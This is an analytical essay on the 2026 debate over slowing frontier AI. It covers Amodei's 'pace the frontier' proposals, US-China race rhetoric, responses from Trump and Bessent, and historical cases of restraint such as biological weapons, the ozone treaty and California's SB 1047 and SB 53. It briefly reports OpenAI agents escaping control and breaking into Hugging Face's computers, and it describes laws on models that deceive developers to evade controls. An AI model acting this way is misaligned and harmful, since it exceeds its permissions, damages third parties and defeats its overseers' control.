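3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

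Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult and need government support. He probably meant competition law, since an agreement among rivals to hold back their products looks much like a cartel. Computer companies faced a similar legal risk in the early 1980s when they wanted to do research together, and Congress reduced it.

Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, posted "Dario is right". According to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026), Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering a slowdown. OpenAI had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen the safeguards.

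### How much slowing the American lead allows

Amodei promised that companies could do this safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also said that AI companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, he argued, those projects could pull ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticizes this limit.

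Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but the best Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones. By his own rule, American companies could not take that much time unless their lead grew or China slowed down too. He therefore asked the government to keep its restrictions on chips and to seek an agreement with China.

Amodei had already argued in 2025 that a longer lead would leave time for safety. The new plan at least included a way to make American companies use their lead for safety, which is an improvement on *2028*, Anthropic's paper of that May.

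Amodei wrote less carefully about China than about the Hugging Face attack. He agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He wrote that Chinese projects would run the risks "that US companies are carefully preventing" and, even without an accident, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

The remark about American care is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Amodei wrote the essay because an American company had lost control of its agents, and he admitted that his own company had also had incidents. Chinese laboratories publish fewer safety tests, so he may be right that they are less careful. But unless he meant American companies that had already adopted his plan, he was applying the kind of double standard that Kaufmann lists among the signs of threat inflation.

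Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He objects that Amodei never says what a lead consists of. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, more factories or better military software, and a model's high test score does not mean its country can build drones. A lead may also disappear when the next model comes out. He finds a deeper contradiction in Amodei's picture of the future, in which AI may escape human control but Chinese AI will obey the Chinese state.

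Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more hopeful about the lead. Parrack, who works at the research group Forethought, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which matters more than being a few months ahead in research. As AI systems do more of the research themselves, a country can use extra chips to run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. It can also put more AI workers into its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. Parrack concludes that the United States could slow down for a time and still have the means to stay ahead.

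Parrack considers a serious objection, that China might pool its chips when the United States could not. If four American companies divided their country's chips equally, each would have only about twice as many as a single Chinese project that used all of China's. The American advantage would also shrink if export controls failed, so Parrack's case for slowing down depends on keeping them.

Getting China to agree is another difficulty. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Yet many Americans would accept a slowdown only if the United States stayed in first place. Bernard Baruch's 1946 plan for the atomic bomb had the same defect. Salib proposes that American officials offer to give up their power to throttle China's progress in exchange for a slowdown on both sides. He would therefore trade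 away the chip controls that Amodei wanted to keep during the talks.

### The replies from Washington

Bessent had stated his priorities before Amodei wrote about pacing. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. On 8 September, at an event held by the news site Breitbart, he said that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter". *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) also quotes him as saying there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won.

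Bessent accepted that AI was dangerous, and in April he had summoned the heads of Wall Street's banks to discuss Mythos. But he put the rivalry with China first. Four days after the Breitbart event, Amodei, who had written the most prominent warning about AI, cited Bessent and so adopted the government's description of China.

Trump at first rejected the danger. On 13 September, at his golf resort in Ireland, he blamed "negative forces" for claims about things that he said would not happen (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He told reporters there that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also gave a milder forecast, that AI would do "more good than bad" (Hagstrom, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*, 2026).

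Trump went further the next day, calling the risks a "hoax" and himself a sufficient guardrail (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). He described the efforts to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

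These statements are hard to reconcile. If AI is so powerful that the country that wins the AI race wins everything, it is also powerful enough to do great harm when something goes wrong. Trump could have answered that American companies have their systems under control, but the attack on Hugging Face was evidence against that. Amodei had asked how to keep AI systems under control, and Trump instead answered that slowing down would help China. He had also changed the question in May, when he called off the signing of an order on testing.

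The government's actions soon became more cautious than the president's words. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Bessent kept chip controls out of the proposal, and China did not immediately say whether it would accept, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Hyams wanted the two countries' leaders to make AI safety a shared priority during President Xi Jinping's upcoming visit to the White House. By November, Amodei (2026) was praising the White House in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for setting up an incident-reporting hotline with China.

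Bessent proposed cooperation with China less than two weeks after saying that nothing would matter if China won. The two positions are compatible, just as the American and Soviet governments set up a hotline during the Cold War while both kept building missiles. Neither side would lose its position in the race by sharing an alert about a runaway swarm, which is probably why this was the easiest part of Amodei's third step to achieve.

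At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards. The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Trump also used the occasion to support more data centres and rename AI "Super Intelligence", according to the headline of TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026).

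On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). His choice of an intelligence chief suggests that he saw AI mainly as a national security issue, although someone has to watch for foreign attacks whichever danger comes first.

By November Trump had stopped denying that AI posed risks. Early that month he said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

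The first of these statements is close to Amodei's rule, since both men would accept some delay if America stayed ahead. They disagreed about how much America could delay without losing its lead, and above all about whether the law should require a delay. In November Trump acknowledged the danger but still gave priority to competing with China, and he let the companies decide how careful to be.

### Sincere, self-serving or a gift to China?

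Dave Karpf, who has spent years critiquing what technology executives write, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why anyone should let the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two quarters in a row, and was preparing to sell shares to the public with talk of a $30 trillion market. If every company slowed down by the same amount, Anthropic would keep its lead.

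Karpf objects to who makes the decision, so his objection would hold even if Amodei's warning were entirely true and sincere. Amodei's plan partly addresses this, since he wanted governments to require the other companies to admit outside evaluators and acknowledged that society must have a say. For the time being, however, Anthropic was deciding for itself how much to slow down.

Amodei's views on legislation are evidence against the most cynical reading. In the November essay he opposed a broad federal ban on state AI laws and wanted states to be free to go further than Congress in most areas. He also wrote that complying with an AI law should not shield a company from liability for harm caused by its negligence. A company that only wanted to avoid lawsuits and awkward state rules would ask for the opposite, as OpenAI did in 2025.

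Amodei's requests about China are more open to suspicion. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already urged tighter export controls in July to extend the American lead. In November Amodei backed three bills on chips. The attack on Hugging Face gave no new reason for these requests, because the agents were American, but it did support outside evaluators and a slower pace. Like OpenAI after DeepSeek's R1, Anthropic attached an older request to new evidence, but it also made new requests that followed from that evidence.

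Some people who fear AI also criticized Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the bills and most of the proposed principles. But he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still "woefully inadequate", and that by racing to build superintelligence the company encourages others to race as well. On the argument about China, he agrees with Amodei that America has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

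Chinese officials focused on the passage about their country. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global efforts to govern AI, according to the Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). A day earlier, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported complaints that the proposed curbs were "hostile" and "groundless" in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). The experts in the state-run *Global Times* also saw the curbs only as containment.

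These are interested parties, and a government that wants American chips will naturally call the controls groundless. But they are right that a plan in which China slows down, gets no advanced chips and stays behind offers the country very little except protection from an American accident.

Chinese leaders see dangers in AI, but *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, suggests that they worry less about rogue agents than about people using AI to tear society apart. She calls "pace the frontier" an "incredibly hollow phrase", but thinks the Chinese government should work with others on threats that both sides recognize. Obvious candidates would be cybercrime and incidents like the one at Hugging Face, since a swarm that attacks targets at random could just as easily hit a company in Shenzhen.

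Elliot Leavy reached the opposite conclusion to the Chinese critics. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), he argues that a country can win either by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan endangers both. He writes that China already leads in open models, and that one of them, Qwen, had three billion downloads in six months. A company cannot recall a model that anyone can download, so rules requiring someone to stay in charge of every model would end American open models.

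Leavy is right that open-weight models fit badly with such a system. But American companies had fallen behind in open models before anyone slowed down, mostly because they prefer to sell access to their best models. Downloads also measure popularity, and a model can be popular because it is cheap. His second point is stronger. If superintelligence is near and the first country to build it wins for good, then even a short delay is dangerous, as Aschenbrenner argued in 2024. But hurrying is also dangerous if nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, and Leavy's case depends on that problem being smaller than Amodei, Altman and Musk believe.

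The evidence supports reading the essay as both sincere and self-serving. A slowdown could fairly be called "a gift to China" if only Americans observed it and it lasted longer than their lead. No company had agreed to anything close to that by December.

### What changed by December

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) the company compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described a similar arrangement with METR and three other organizations. The four organizations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

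Outside evaluators may turn out to be the most useful result of the September essay. A promise to slow down is worth little if nobody can check it, and the security specialists who doubted Anthropic's espionage report in 2025 had complained that nobody could check its claims. But both companies invited their evaluators voluntarily, and either could presumably end that access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

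On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published the second essay. He proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from completely taking over its own development, and measures to pace frontier AI development. He still rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

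He also announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. The company stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

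In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers keep working on smaller models in the meantime and its competitors do not have to wait.

The estimate comes from a model of the future and could be far off. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, Anthropic would have used up less than a month of the American lead. If that lead is three months, 3 days is about 3 percent of the delay that Amodei's rule allows. There is therefore very little support for the fear that this slowdown would let China win the race. Anthropic also can't claim to have gained much of the extra year or two that Amodei thought would make AI safer. The six weeks may still help the company secure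 its own systems, which was the stated purpose.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September, introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the magazine Reason, objected that the bill would cover systems already in use. By December the bill had not become law, and Casar had made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban is close to Amodei's proposed speed limit, so Casar and Amodei, whose company was worth more than a trillion dollars, now agreed on one of the main things to restrict.

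On the day Amodei published his second essay, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

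Burnham's proposal treats humanity as the thing to protect, which Buzan and Wæver would call macrosecuritization. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but the proposal would need both governments to agree just after they had spent the autumn accusing each other. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting for international agreement may delay British regulation for a long time.

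### Did the audience accept the race argument?

Trump took part in the debate and was also the most important person to persuade, because he could sign or refuse an order. He plainly accepted that America must beat China, but he signed the accord, so he did not think this ruled out every precaution. In Congress, the argument about beating China had so far helped to prevent a federal safety law, but it had not persuaded enough members to abolish the states' laws.

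The public is harder to judge. For a report called *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), Gallup asked 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 to choose between two policies. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Gallup's partner in the study, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is unlikely to favor a slowdown, since Eric Schmidt founded it to continue the work of his commission on AI and national security.

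The question mentioned slower development but not China, so it cannot show how many of the 80 percent would change their minds if told that China would pull ahead. Kaufmann thinks this argument can break up a majority. To measure its effect, a pollster would have to ask two randomly chosen groups the same question, mentioning China to only one of them, and compare the answers.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an experiment of this kind in June 2018, long before ChatGPT, and published it in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They surveyed 2,000 American adults. Some read a nationalist message about staying ahead in AI, some read about the risks of an arms race, some read an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read none of these. All were then asked how strongly they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind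 China, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race.

On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. The nationalist message did little to change their views. Only the warning about an arms race had a clear effect, lowering agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. The result is weak evidence of opinion in 2026, when AI is part of most people's lives and China's models are famous, but it suggests that people who hear about a race do not automatically want to speed up.

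Trump had repeatedly warned that anyone who held up the building of data centres was helping China. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, most of which would restrict them in some way, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. The race with China did not outweigh opponents' worries about electricity bills and water and air pollution. Those were their main concerns, so this was not a vote on whether AI might escape control.

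## Warnings that led to restraint

Some warnings did slow a technology down, so the cases in which people turned a warning into an argument for speed cannot show on their own how often that happens. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, governments agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and California passed a safety law for frontier AI in 2025. These cases differ from the atomic bomb and the missile gap in how useful the technology was, what people would lose by giving it up, whether anyone could check that others were complying, and whether people feared a particular rival.

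### Ten threats to humanity

Nathan Sears compared ten dangers that people had described as threats to all of humanity, to learn why the great powers agreed to act on some and not others. Belfield describes this work in *Nathan Sears* (2023), a tribute that followed Sears's early death. By Sears's count, four of the warnings were at least partly successful. They concerned biological weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons, the ozone hole, and nuclear winter (the fear that smoke from burning cities would block out the sun). The other six concerned international control of atomic energy, a complete ban on nuclear weapons, global warming, the later "climate emergency", the loss of biodiversity, and AI.

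Sears counted a case as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the subject called the danger a threat to humanity's existence and proposed extraordinary measures, but governments did too little to reduce it. He studied three cases in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

Nathan Sears concluded that the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree about the threat. In his abstract, on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argues that they can agree when their leaders see humanity as being in danger. When leaders think first of their own nation, they fear "the Other" more than the danger itself. Which view prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, on the strength and interests of competing domestic groups, and on what the leaders believe.

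Part of this result is true by definition. If "failure" means that governments did not reduce the danger, then failure leaves people in danger, and no case study is needed to show it. The claim that national thinking causes the failure does need evidence. To test it, a historian would have to establish how leaders saw a danger before they decided what to do about it. Otherwise, the historian may count a treaty as the "agreement among the great powers" that is supposed to explain it. Leaders who decide to keep a weapon can also find national reasons for it afterwards.

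Some of the verdicts are debatable too. Belfield asks whether the ban on biological weapons was a success, given that the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale, and suggests that limits on missile defences should have been counted as a success. The verdict on AI was early, since Sears defended his dissertation in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023, *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears*), a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Because there are only ten cases and their classification depends so much on judgment, four successes out of ten is not a reliable rate.

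### Biological weapons

In 1963 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist with a summer job at the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, toured Fort Detrick, the Army's centre for biological weapons in Maryland. He asked about a seven-storey building with fake windows. His guide, a colonel, said the Army made anthrax spores there because anthrax would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs.

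Meselson thought the best reason for the United States to give up biological weapons was that they were cheap. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he says the country should want to keep strategic weapons "so expensive that nobody could afford them but us". A country with thousands of nuclear warheads would gain little from a cheap way to kill the people of a city, but many poorer countries would gain a great deal.

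Meselson's argument was about national advantage but led to restraint, so it does not fit Sears's scheme very well. The MAUD Committee had written in 1941 that no nation would risk being without a weapon that others might have. Meselson saw that a nation can be safer if nobody, including itself, has the weapon.

Meselson had little success at first, although he helped persuade more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological weapons, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). Then Richard Nixon won the 1968 election and chose Henry Kissinger, a friend of Meselson's from Harvard, as his national security adviser. Kissinger ran into Meselson at Boston airport and asked what he should do about "your thing". Meselson offered to write him some papers.

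A six-month government review found that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. Meselson recalls that Fort Detrick had great trouble interesting the armed forces in them. A commander has to know how many aircraft to send, which depends on how many germs it takes to infect a person. The Army had an accurate figure for one disease, tularemia, because hundreds of Seventh-day Adventists who refused to fight had let researchers infect and then cure them.

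*Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, questions whether the weapons were useless, since secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. It suggests that Nixon wanted to mislead other countries into thinking such weapons were not worth the effort, because he feared a "poor man's atomic bomb". It also points to the criticism his government faced over its use of herbicides in Vietnam. The first explanation is close to Meselson's argument. If the weapons worked, the United States had even more reason to keep other countries from wanting them.

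On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, which took about three years. He said in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969) that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". He spoke publicly of humanity, though the case made to him had been about American interests. He also backed a British draft treaty that until then only Canada had supported.

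In a written statement the same day, Nixon (1969) said that the decision would not leave the country open to surprise by an enemy "who does not observe these rational restraints". He did not name the enemy. American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programmes, and scientists would continue defensive research. (The Nixon Foundation overstates the decision when it writes that he stopped all research.) Nixon could take the risk because he still had nuclear weapons, and he told his speechwriter William Safire that he would use them against anyone who attacked with germs.

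The announcement left open what to do about toxins, poisons that living things produce but that chemists can also make. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them all, the State Department wanted to give them all up, and Kissinger recommended keeping only those made by chemists. Meselson's paper had included a passage on the president's credibility, which borrowed a newspaper editorial's question about how a president could renounce nerve gas and accept botulism. Nixon gave up all toxins. Meselson recalled Kissinger later telling him that only this passage had mattered to the president, who otherwise did not care much about toxins. This is an old memory of a private conversation, but it fits the rest of the story, in which Nixon gave up weapons he valued little.

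### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It was the first treaty to ban the production of a whole class of weapons of mass destruction, and 189 countries have now joined it. Because it has no inspection system, it was easier to agree on than the Baruch Plan, which would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to outsiders.

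The Soviet Union signed the convention, became one of its three official custodians, and then broke it. In April 1974 it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. Its scientists engineered germs to resist antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Meselson, whom the American government consulted, found their explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led the expedition that disproved it.

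Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme and shown Soviet scientists that the American one had ended.

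Countries tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the United States left the talks in 2001. Meselson, who had taken part as an American delegate, blames the drug makers' trade association, which assumed that its members would not want visitors in their factories. After the United States had pulled out, he asked Roy Vagelos, who had run the drug company Merck, about inspections. Vagelos said he would have welcomed them, because a drug company's valuable secrets are in its laboratories and it already invited the public into its factories. Meselson's account is incomplete, since American officials also argued that inspectors would miss cheating and might expose secrets of the country's defences against germs.

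Meselson still thinks a treaty is worth having even without inspections. His reason comes from a Soviet negotiator, who asked him to imagine a committee deciding whether to build biological weapons. If there is a treaty, someone from the foreign ministry can object that getting caught would destroy the leader's credibility in every other negotiation. The objection evidently did not stop the Soviet government. It may have stopped others, but Meselson admits it is very hard to say whether more countries would have built such weapons without the convention.

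Giving up germ weapons did not obviously weaken the United States, because it could deter a Soviet attack by other means. Soviet scientists, however, went on to make more dangerous germs than the ones Nixon had destroyed, so the world was not clearly safer. A government can accept a ban without inspection if a rival would gain little by cheating. People who, like Aschenbrenner, expect superintelligence to defeat even a nuclear power believe that cheating would give a rival a decisive advantage, so they have good reason to reject a similar treaty on AI.

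### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs are very stable, which made them safe to use at home, but Molina and Rowland realized that the same stability would let CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would split off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. It then loses that atom to a loose oxygen atom and can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

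The warning that CFCs could damage the ozone layer was at first a calculation that nobody had confirmed in the stratosphere. Even so, many Americans stopped buying aerosols, and the government banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. It looked for substitutes for several years, then cut back that research around 1980, when new rules began to seem unlikely.

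In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Nobody had predicted so large a loss. Satellite images of the "hole" followed, but scientists had not yet settled its cause when governments met in Montreal.

DuPont reversed its position in September 1986 and supported international limits on CFCs. It said it could have substitutes in about five years if regulation made them worth producing. The substitutes cost more, so no customer would buy them while CFCs remained cheap and legal. American producers also feared that Congress would restrict them alone. They had already lost the spray-can market at home while European companies kept theirs, so they preferred a treaty that bound everyone. Foreign competition gave the CFC producers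 a reason to extend the rules to their competitors, whereas OpenAI and others used it in 2025 to argue for fewer rules.

On 16 September 1987, two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that through 2075 the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $3 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. By the agency's figures, the United States would have gained even if it had acted alone.

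DuPont still resisted a complete end to CFCs. In early March 1988, three senators reminded its chairman of the 1975 promise, and he replied that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Less than two weeks later, an international panel reported that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere, and before the end of the month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The new evidence clearly mattered, but it also helped that CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales and that the company was ahead of most competitors in developing replacements.

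In Yandle's terms, DuPont was the bootlegger and the environmentalists were the Baptists, because DuPont expected to profit from a ban that they wanted for other reasons. But the ban reduced the danger the chemists had warned about, so their warning still served its purpose. Governments later tightened the protocol to require a full phase-out, and the ozone layer over Antarctica should recover by about 2066, according to a 2022 United Nations assessment.

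Checking was also much easier than with germs, because anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed, without having to inspect a factory, that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

Hobson and Corry object to Sears's way of thinking, arguing that talk of a single "humanity" hides how unequally people cause and suffer from global dangers. The protocol also took this inequality into account. Rich countries had used most of the CFCs. Poorer ones received ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for the change. Without the extra time and money, China and India might well not have joined.

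Governments that acted quickly on ozone did much less about the climate in the same years. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov examine the climate debates of 1987 to 1992 and earlier debates on atomic energy. They argue that leaders in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" global threats, treating them as lasting conditions instead of emergencies to be ended. But separate states also reached the ozone agreement, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Cost explains more of the difference, because DuPont could replace CFCs within a few years, while whole economies ran on coal and oil.

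### California's two AI safety bills

Frontier AI is far more useful than anthrax, and no company has a harmless substitute for it. The California legislature nevertheless passed Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in 2024. The publication Transformer calls it the first American proposal to require safety tests before the release of powerful models. Opponents argued, among other things, that it would help China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which required much less.

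| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train | Developers of models above the same number of calculations; most duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish an edited copy | Publish one and follow it |
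| Releasing a model | Forbidden if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published report on the model and its risks |
| Emergency shutdown | The developer must be able to switch the model off | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year | None, though developers must disclose any use of outside evaluators |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
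| Employees who raise concerns | Protected | Protected |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

The argument about China cannot explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, because opponents of state AI laws used it both times. In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead", as Transformer reports. Fear of China was probably stronger by the time Newsom signed SB 53, because DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025.

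Newsom's veto message objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. It did not mention China. SB 53 also covers only the largest models, so his objection to that limit cannot have been decisive unless he later changed his mind. After the veto, he sought advice on regulating frontier AI from a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Their June 2025 report recommended disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener built SB 53 around these ideas.

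The more important difference was that SB 53 placed a lighter burden on companies. SB 1047 could have kept a finished model off the market and led to fines of $10 million or more. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish the kind of safety plans that the leading ones had already promised to write. Anthropic endorsed it, and OpenAI and Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, opposed SB 53 much less strongly. Its revenue threshold spared start-ups, so the best argument against the earlier bill no longer applied.

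SB 53 is therefore a modest form of restraint. A company now breaks the law if it publishes a safety plan and then ignores it, or if it lies about the risks of its models, but it does not have to delay a model or make its plan strict. There are no inspectors, so the state depends heavily on employees who are willing to speak up. Western governments depended on Pasechnik in a similar way, but he had to defect, whereas SB 53 protects employees who come forward.

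The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and only California's attorney general can seek fines under it. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI had rated its new programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company had released it without safeguards required by its published plan. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that the plan's wording had been unclear. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The dispute shows that the law can turn a voluntary promise into a legal question, but that much still depends on a document the company writes itself.

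The attack on Hugging Face that summer exposed a gap in SB 53. The law requires developers to report losing control of a model if this causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers but didn't physically hurt anyone, so it is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the attack.

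Californians cannot easily judge how well companies are complying, because incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services are confidential. The office must begin publishing yearly anonymized summaries in January 2027, unless Congress overrides the law first.
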